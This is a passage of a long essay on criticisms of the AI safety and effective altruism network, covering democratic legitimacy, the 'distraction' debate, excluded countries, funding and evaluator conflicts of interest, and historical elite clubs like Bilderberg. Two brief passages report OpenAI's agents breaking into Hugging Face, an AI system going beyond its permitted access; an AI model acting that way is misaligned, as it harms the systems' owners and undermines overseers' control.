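Values can also change how large a risk looks. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be. Suppose a technology has a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, the expected loss is a trillion lives, more than a million times as large, even though the probability is the same.

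This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to AI, though. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a few decades, almost everyone would consider it a top priority, even without counting future people. The dispute would then be mainly about the probability, which is a factual question, though there is no agreed way to settle it. Cremer and Kemp thought the case on AI so speculative that it partly expressed researchers' "personal preferences, biases, and imagination". But they wrote this in 2021, before ChatGPT and before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and researchers can now study some of what they previously had to imagine.

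Values matter more in the choice of remedy. The philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommended research into making very advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate but expects little good from such AI could want to stop its development. The network has since divided on this, and the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023. Bostrom proposed having everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones to guard against inventions that could devastate civilisation. AI experts have no special knowledge of how much freedom people should give up for safety.

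Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a related complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. Governments were then turning to AI safety researchers, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit AI's present and future dangers. Lazar summarises this approach as considering the risks of an AI system in the context of the social systems around it. For instance, an engineer may find out how to make a model do what its owner wants without asking whether the owner should have that much power.

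Their title is about standing, but much of this argument is about competence. A technical network could answer it by recruiting social scientists, without giving the public any more say. Some AI safety researchers did begin talking to specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between the two groups, with Lazar among the organisers.

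The word "safety" can also hide a choice of values. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could pass one test and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the narrower meaning in a speech timed to the Bletchley summit. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that even this speech anchored policy to "safe AI". He may be right, but the speech shows that an elected politician could contest the network's priorities just as governments were meeting to discuss them.

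### Cremer and Kemp's proposals and their reception

Cremer and Kemp anticipated the objection that they were criticising scholars, not decision-makers, and answered that these scholars were rapidly and intentionally gaining influence. The UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks in a report, Boris Johnson had referred to the philosopher Toby Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. They called the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that random selection would be unlikely to produce and that has decision-making powers. The field clearly meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second, because politicians still make the decisions even when they cite its scholars.

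Most of their proposals are about good scholarly practice. They want researchers to study how likely catastrophes are separately from which futures would be good, and to state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They also want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values, and to borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which study people's vulnerability and the dangers of the response as well as the hazard itself. The radical proposal is that the field's policy recommendations should go through citizens' assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens".

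Democracies don't require other groups, such as civil rights organisations, to get an assembly's permission before recommending a law. Cremer and Kemp justify the requirement on the grounds that fear of extinction can license extreme measures. They point out that the nuclear threat led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. This is a good reason for democratic control over emergency powers, but governments take those powers, so the control should probably apply to them.

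Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better decisions, citing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But the model assumes that all the problem-solvers judge solutions by the same standard. Cremer and Kemp's main point is that people disagree about what a good future would be, so the model doesn't cover the cases most important to their argument.

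In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that its two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers told them that the community welcomed criticism, then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer didn't know whether that fear was justified. She wanted effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical work.

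Funders publicly denied the threat. William MacAskill, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, replied that he was excited to fund in-depth criticism. Another respondent said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and EA Funds, another grantmaker, also offered to pay for critiques. Other readers criticized the paper itself. One found it "poorly argued" because it covered too much, and complained that it left out how a democratic process could include future generations, who can't vote. The same reader asked what "tried to prevent" meant, and Cremer's post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

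The funders' assurances seem to count in the community's favour, and Open Book Publishers later published the paper as a book chapter. But researchers who depend on a handful of donors may keep quiet even if no donor would punish them. Cremer reported that many effective altruists had thanked the authors privately and said they wouldn't have dared to write the paper themselves. If that is right, the network's members have been less free to dispute its priorities than its public replies suggest.

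### Whether one risk crowds out another

Many in the AI ethics community think the network pushes their problems off the public agenda. Other groups would have much less to complain about if it only added a problem. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

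Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" in two steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms. They reject most of this, arguing that ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than talk of doom does, and that executives were already powerful. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

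Swoboda and colleagues also rely on *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), which found that Google searches on AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. But this doesn't rule out displacement, because if ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally, interest in AI ethics might have grown even faster without competition from existential risk. Similarly, Newsom's bills show that present harms got some attention, but not that they got as much as they would have otherwise.

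An experiment gives better evidence because it has a comparison group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Each participant saw five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely these were and how much they would matter. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one study they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect fell just short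 of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the next, larger study. Whichever headlines they saw, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but it is little evidence about how editors, legislators or funders behave. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, whereas front pages, committee calendars and grant budgets have limited room. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the safety and ethics communities as struggling over "scarce resources", including attention and funding. So the distraction argument is probably wrong about public opinion but could still be right about Congress. Nobody has shown that news coverage of extinction displaced coverage of bias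 or surveillance, and neither Grunewald's search figures nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could show it.

The conflict also depends on the remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A law requiring companies to disclose more about their models could serve both communities. But money spent removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge.

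### Countries without a seat

Americans left out of a debate in Washington can at least vote for someone there, but most of the world's people can't. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) checked which countries had joined seven prominent international AI initiatives. Seven countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 belonged to none. The UN's press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, compared these figures with the UN's 193 member states and warned that others could impose AI's effects on most people "without their having any say".

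| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of seven is partly an artefact of the sample, which includes a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, so no more than the seven G7 countries could have been party to every initiative. The figure of 118 is more reliable. Removing the G7 statement would not change it, because all the G7 countries had also joined other initiatives. But the advisory body left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 that were open to every member. It also counted countries as parties mainly on the basis of whether they had endorsed the relevant document, which is a loose measure of influence. Even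 so, nine of the 118 countries rank among the top 60 AI nations, according to the advisory body's slides.

The AI safety network is not responsible for most of this. Governments decided whom to invite, and the G7 and the G20 had chosen their members long before AI safety was a political issue. Besides the G7 statement, the sample consists of principles from the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the two summits were mainly about the network's concerns. Bletchley's signatories included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well as India and China, which made it much less exclusive than the G7. Without the summits, at least as many countries would have been in none of the initiatives.

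The network bears more responsibility for what the summits discussed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* (2024) criticises the existential-risk framing as a concern of wealthy parties in the global North that overlooks suffering elsewhere, and gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. But the paper also finds the usual list of immediate harms inadequate for poorer countries, so the AI ethics community can't assume it speaks for those countries either. A government's exclusion from a meeting also doesn't show what it would have asked for there. Some of the 118 might have wanted stricter controls on advanced AI, and others might mainly have wanted access to it.

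Some people in the network, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-time existential-risk researcher at Cambridge, have tried to involve more countries. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) proposed a system centred on the UN, with fair representation for all countries and protection against major global risks. The group worked under the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese state backing, and China has its own reasons to prefer the UN to forums that Western countries dominate. The UN has since agreed to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance for all its members. People in the network who have influence with a government can't invite the missing countries themselves, but they can ask for them to be included, and they are responsible for whether they do.

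## The case that the network serves its donors or the AI companies

The democratic objection would apply even if everyone in the AI safety network were selfless, but many critics accuse the network of serving its donors or the companies it warns about. Critics on the left say that talk of distant catastrophe spares AI companies from rules on the harm their products do now. Investors and Trump administration officials say that rich donors spread fear to win regulation that protects the biggest companies from competition. Some people who take the danger of AI very seriously say that the network has grown too close to Anthropic and its rivals to restrain them. Critics often combine these charges, although the charges partly contradict one another.

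### The charge from the left

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes a more measured argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that extreme ideas such as superintelligence get too much attention when existing models already urgently need rules. This version of the distraction argument doesn't accuse anyone of bad motives. The stronger charge, which does, depends on companies having some way to profit from warnings about their own products.

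Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes what it calls "safety-washing", in which AI company leaders announce that their products could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them before someone worse does. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied that cigarettes were dangerous. Lawmakers who accept the AI leaders' account may come to see the companies as protectors and ask fewer questions about the products they sell today.

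In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger widely read in the rationalist community, thinks the idea of a corporate plot is clearly false. He points out that in 2013 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had no job in technology but was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Researchers without ties to the big companies are about as worried as those who work there. Some people also gave up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Transformer also reports that, according to a former OpenAI researcher, the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, which would be odd if the company profited from fear.

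Alexander gives strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a company can still benefit from sincere warnings. Even if Amodei has believed since 2013 that AI is dangerous, Anthropic could still benefit when lawmakers regard it as the responsible firm. Evidence about motives can't settle whether the policies that follow from the warnings favour the companies.

### The charge from investors and the Trump administration

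In October 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture here means that an established company gets rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. This can happen even if no one lies about the danger. A safety audit costing a few million dollars, for example, would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup.

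The attacks multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. On 14 September, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. On 15 September, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) presented the accusation of a coordinated campaign to Fox News's readers. On 17 September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI.

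Government officials also criticized the effective altruism movement. The Pentagon used a slogan about "Americanism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". According to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), an internal White House memo accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' concern for farmed shrimp.

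These attacks mix two complaints that don't fit together well. One is that effective altruism restrains the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of helping to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The other is financial. In a post on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that the movement's main funder holds so much Anthropic stock that the groups it pays can't afford to let the company fail. But *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) accuses effective altruists of seeking a government-mandated slowdown, which donors who wanted that stock to rise would have little reason to fund. The complaints could both be true if a slowdown hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. A company that is ahead when everyone slows down may well stay ahead, but that depends on the rules.

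The accusers have interests too. Nolan and Forlini report that the administration wants to avoid AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China and fears that a slowdown would bring down stock prices, which AI companies have raised. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. The charge could still be true despite these interests, as could the warnings despite Moskovitz's money.

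### The charge from people who fear AI

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had developed the second complaint, about beliefs, two months earlier. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't help with that, because such people would be acting on principle.

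Sources disagree about how close the effective altruism movement is to Anthropic. Writing from the left, Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. eNCA describes Amodei as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who now denies any link to it. These accounts are compatible, since a company can keep friends, staff and donors from a movement that its chief executive has left.

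Stock market listings would make the financial ties much closer. Many AI researchers with ties to effective altruism own shares in their employers, and Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, reports that charities are already courting them. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, estimates the money available for philanthropy at well over $100 billion. Charities would know, without being told, that donors who still had much of their wealth in Anthropic shares would lose money if a campaign for strict limits on the company succeeded.

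The main reply is that outsiders can't judge these companies without getting close to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has to assess complicated arguments about how companies train their models and why the results are safe. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it therefore needs staff who might otherwise work at the companies.

People in the network also criticise Anthropic openly. In October 2026, after a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction very seriously and credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture. But he has his own readers, so he risks little by criticising the company. Criticism from organisations that hope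 for money from Anthropic's staff would be stronger evidence of the network's independence.

### What the charges predict

The three charges lead to different expectations about policy. If the critics on the left are correct, the network should support rules for imaginary future systems and take no interest in rules on present harms. If Sacks is correct, it should support rules that cost small firms more than large ones, and the large ones should welcome them. If Williams is correct, it should settle for rules that the companies can accept.

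The 2023 campaign for licensing is the best evidence for Sacks's accusation, since licences usually burden newcomers most and OpenAI's chief executive also wanted them. But Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses of directing the campaign, opposed them.

SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harms that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, fits Sacks's charge much less well. Its sponsors included the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all startups, though investors argued that startups building on large companies' open models would suffer indirectly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Their opposition also counts against the left's charge, because companies that used talk of catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms should have preferred this bill to one on discrimination or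 copyright. However, as the left would expect, the bill did nothing about present harms.

Anthropic's role in SB 1047 gives some support to Williams. The company asked for amendments that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The sponsors kept supporting the weakened bill. They may have deferred too much to Anthropic, or they may just have wanted to pass a bill.

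In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Encode, a youth-led group that had also sponsored SB 1047, campaigned against the ban alongside civil rights and child safety organisations, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes and biased algorithms as well as laws on catastrophic risk, so part of the network helped to protect rules on present harms while also protecting its own bills. The episode counts against the claim that the network keeps rules on present harms from becoming law, but it doesn't show that the network would have campaigned for those rules if its own bills hadn't been at risk.

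None of these positions would have stopped the companies from building more powerful systems, which is Williams's point. Some of the network has called for stopping them. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. Its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, not from Moskovitz or AI company staff. One organisation doesn't establish a pattern, but Williams would expect the groups that depend least on AI money to make the boldest demands.

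### Jobs, money and marriages

Transformer, an AI policy publication, described these ties in an article that also disclosed that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from Longview Philanthropy, another funder. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found similar links among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He notes exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

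Some careers have passed through several parts of the network:

| Person | AI company | Funder or evaluator | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley | Policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, hired by Amodei | AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy | Runs Guidelight, a nonprofit that helped organise AI employees' July 2026 letter on slowing AI development |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre; married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving |
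| Joe Carlsmith | Joined Anthropic in late 2025 | Previously at Open Philanthropy | |

Grants connect organisations whose staff may never have worked together. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI measures trends in AI progress, and many arguments about how fast the danger is growing draw on its figures, which Coefficient Giving helped pay for.

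Transformer doesn't treat these ties as sinister. Few people worked on AI safety for most of a decade, so it is unsurprising that they know each other, and marriages between colleagues also happen in academia. Its sources said that people generally handle the tensions in good faith, but the article concluded that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. Its account of the ties is more credible because it embarrasses the publication's own funder. The reassurance about good faith suits that funder, so readers have more reason to seek independent confirmation of it.

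### What a conflict of interest proves

People have a conflict of interest when their job is to judge something fairly and they would gain from judging it one way. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict before hearing any evidence, and still has it after ruling against the company. So a conflict doesn't prove that anyone was biased or that a conclusion is false, though it matters more when nobody else can check the work.

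Honesty isn't complete protection against financial bias. In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter wondered how anybody could care more about shares than about human survival. Another replied that people will rarely see clearly that a particular decision puts survival at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the stakes are unclear. This seems right, and it applies especially to evaluators, because much of their work is judging ambiguous evidence.

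Bass wrote of METR that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". His evidence was indirect. He said that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into the foundation Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures supports the organisations that fund METR. He estimated that the stock was by then worth more than $7.7 billion. Barnes has said that METR had never accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations, and METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees. So the payroll claim is false as stated. But neither practice excludes money from a foundation that owns a great deal of Anthropic stock, so Bass's concern about indirect funding is reasonable if his figures are right.

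METR depends on the companies for more than money, since they have given it access to their models and free use of them for research. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

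Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

Critics who cite a conflict of interest should also say which findings they would expect it to produce. METR would be expected to play down the risks of Anthropic's models if it wanted the company to prosper, and to exaggerate them if it wanted to spread fear. Bass accuses METR and its allies of both motives. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's latest risk report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. This counts against the suspicion that METR is lenient, but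 a critic who thinks METR spreads fear could cite it as confirmation. If critics would treat any finding as confirmation, METR's actual findings can't support their suspicion.

Campaign donations raise the same difficulty. They may have influenced Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, but the timing of the bill doesn't show it. Wang points out that Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to his 2025–26 campaign. But the break-in was also the kind of evidence that Lieu had said in 2024 he would need before legislating.

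### Who amplified the backlash

In a September 2026 analysis for Model Republic, Johnston in turn accused the accusers of a paid campaign. The posts he examined repeatedly claimed, among other things, that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR isn't trustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. The industry-linked sources included Andreessen Horowitz and the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Some commentators on the left also dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Johnston used keyword searches to find accounts that were already spreading the attacks, so his data can't show how much of the overall criticism came from people with industry ties.

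Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published that November, has more direct evidence of a paid campaign. It found that over 80 influencers had likely received money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention sponsorship, but one named the sponsor as Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, but it published its data so that others could check the investigation.

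The promotions had been running for more than a year, so they can't by themselves explain the burst of attacks in September. But they show that some of the apparent public anger at the safety network was probably advertising. Sacks's charge could be correct even if companies paid people to repeat it, and the only way to tell whether the rules the network supports favour incumbents is to examine their details.

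## How private policy clubs gained influence and answered their critics

People accused private groups of steering governments long before effective altruism existed. Historians have had time to study four of those groups: the Bilderberg meetings, the Trilateral Commission, the Club of Rome and the Mont Pelerin Society. Their records bear on two disputed questions about the AI safety network, namely whether people who hold no office can change what governments do and whether a group is harmed when critics call its influence illegitimate.

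### Bilderberg and the common market

In 1952 Joseph Retinger, a Polish-born campaigner for European unity, feared that Western Europeans were turning against the United States. He asked a group of politicians and businessmen, among them Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and the French socialist Guy Mollet, to study why, and then asked Americans to reply. The two sides met in May 1954 at the Hotel de Bilderberg in the Netherlands, and the meetings have continued almost every year since. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

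The earliest meetings are the easiest to study because full transcripts of the first three survive. *Emotions and positive anti-communism during the early Cold War* (Gijswijt, 2024) uses them to trace a debate about how to oppose communism. At the first meeting, several Europeans complained that American anti-communism had become too emotional, and some wanted to offer a positive ideal instead. Three months later, the French parliament rejected a planned European Defence Community, and European integration seemed to have stalled. In March 1955, Mollet told the second meeting that joining the economies of Western Europe would raise living standards and so weaken communism's appeal. The organisers then put integration high on the agenda for September, when participants discussed concrete plans for a common market. Mollet, Walter Hallstein and Robert Marjolin, who all argued for reviving integration,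 later took part in negotiating the 1957 Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community.

George McGhee, an American diplomat who helped to run the meetings, said that the treaty "was nurtured at these meetings". Kantor (2022), in *Global Elite and its Clubs*, accepts this as evidence that Bilderberg influenced Europe. Gijswijt is more cautious. He thinks the search for a positive answer to communism helped to revive European integration, but that economic interests and the question of Germany may have mattered just as much. The dates also support the more cautious view. The foreign ministers of the six future member states had already agreed at Messina in June 1955 to look into a common market, so the September meeting can't have started the process. It probably helped people who already wanted a common market to improve their arguments and find allies.

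Later claims are harder to check. Étienne Davignon, a former European commissioner who chaired the Bilderberg meetings for many years, said they helped bring about the euro, but he gave no details. A former senior American official, who attended for more than a decade, said nothing at Bilderberg affects what happens afterwards. Kantor finds this absurd, and asks why so many busy people would keep travelling to a useless meeting. But a meeting can give the people who attend it very useful contacts and information without changing any government's policy.

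### What attendance lists can show

Kantor's most striking evidence comes from checking which leaders of international organisations had been to Bilderberg. The table counts those who went before they got the job. It covers the leaders he lists up to about 2021, except interim ones.

| Organisation | Leaders listed | Attended Bilderberg first |
|---|---|---|
| NATO (from 1988) | 7 | 7 |
| International Monetary Fund (from 1987) | 6 | 4 |
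| World Bank (from 1986) | 7 | 4 |
| European Commission (from 1985) | 6 | 3 |
| World Trade Organization and its predecessor (from 1993) | 6 | 3 |

Kantor rightly calls this a correlation. The organisers tend to invite politicians who are already rising. NATO's secretaries general have mostly been European ministers who favoured close ties with the United States, and Bilderberg looks for such people. Testing whether attendance helped them would require a comparison with equally promising ministers who were never invited, and Kantor's lists don't allow that.

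There is some evidence of how a contact helped in one case, James Wolfensohn's appointment as president of the World Bank in 1995. Wolfensohn had met Vernon Jordan, a member of Bilderberg's steering committee, at many of the group's meetings. Jordan was a close friend of President Bill Clinton, and *The Guardian* reported that people widely credited Jordan with getting Wolfensohn the job. If so, Jordan's access to the president mattered more than any decision by the group.

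Bilderberg has also failed at what its organisers cared about most, promoting European unity and transatlantic ties. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and talks on an EU-US trade agreement ended that year without a deal. Kantor concludes that the group still has influence but is losing it. These failures show that it isn't all-powerful, but they are weaker evidence of decline, because it also had failures at the start, including the collapse of the European Defence Community.

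### A bribe and a new committee

Bilderberg's worst crisis came from a bribery scandal, not from its influence on policy. In February 1976 witnesses told a US Senate committee that the aircraft company Lockheed had bribed a senior Dutch official. The official was Prince Bernhard, who had chaired Bilderberg from the beginning. *Reframing the Diplomat* (Bloemendal, 2017) traces the consequences through the organisers' letters. Prominent Americans hesitated to accept invitations, and the organisers cancelled that year's meeting. In August a Dutch inquiry found that the prince had taken $1.1 million, and he had to resign as chairman.

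Ernst van der Beugel, the European secretary general, asked the Dutch foreign minister whether the group should close. The minister strongly preferred that it continue because he thought it uniquely useful for talks between Europe and America. The organisers chose a new chairman, gave steering committee members five-year terms, and planned to hand over to a younger generation by 1980, but they kept the ban on quoting anyone.

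The organisers had answered earlier criticism in much the same way. After the student protests of the 1960s, they decided that a fifth to a quarter of participants should be roughly 25 to 40 years old and hold differing views on basic questions of policy. But the media theorist Marshall McLuhan so annoyed them in 1969 that they agreed never to invite him again, and one of them recorded a general feeling that they should invite no more sociologists. Women first attended as full participants in 1972, but a historian whom Bloemendal quotes says the average participant in this period was still a white man in his sixties.

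These reforms changed who attended but did not let outsiders see more. Bilderberg now publishes a list of participants and topics, which is an improvement because a voter can ask a minister why she went and whom she met. Kantor complains that most scholars and journalists had abandoned the subject to conspiracy theorists, and the list also helps to change that. But it does not show what anyone asked for or promised. When the group met in England in 2013, the Labour MP Michael Meacher told Parliament that Bilderberg was not a conspiracy, but that the public was still "entitled to ask some questions", many of which nobody could have answered from a list of names.

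Critics have done Bilderberg very little harm. It lost its chairman and cancelled one meeting over the scandal, but attendance has since grown to about 130 people, from about 70 in the early years. It held its 72nd meeting in Washington in April 2026.

### The Trilateral Commission

In 1972 Bilderberg's organisers considered inviting Japanese participants but decided against it. David Rockefeller, an American banker on the steering committee, then founded the Trilateral Commission in 1973 with the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, bringing in members from North America, Western Europe and Japan. In *The Trilateral Commission*, Dino Knudsen, the first historian to use its archives, traces its founding to American elites' fear that the industrial democracies were drifting apart and their opposition to President Richard Nixon's habit of acting without allies.

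Members must leave the Commission when they enter government, and many did in 1977. Jimmy Carter had joined as governor of Georgia, when few people outside the state knew him. When he became president, his vice-president, his secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, and his national security adviser, Brzezinski, were also former members, which gave the Commission exceptional access to his administration.

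The former Trilateral Commission members in Carter's administration did not pursue a common policy. Brzezinski wanted a harder line towards the Soviet Union than Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and the two fought about it until Vance resigned in 1980 over a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Any Democrat who won in 1976 would probably have appointed some of the same people, because Rockefeller and Brzezinski had recruited members who were already prominent. The Commission may have mattered most to Carter, who had little experience of foreign policy and learned a good deal about it from other members.

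Its members could also meet foreign leaders. In May 1981 Rockefeller led a private group to a three-day conference with China's leaders, not long after China and the United States had begun to normalise relations. *David Rockefeller in Beijing* points out that none of the visitors was an official envoy. The visit shows that a private group could do something very like diplomacy, but it does not show that the group changed China's policy.

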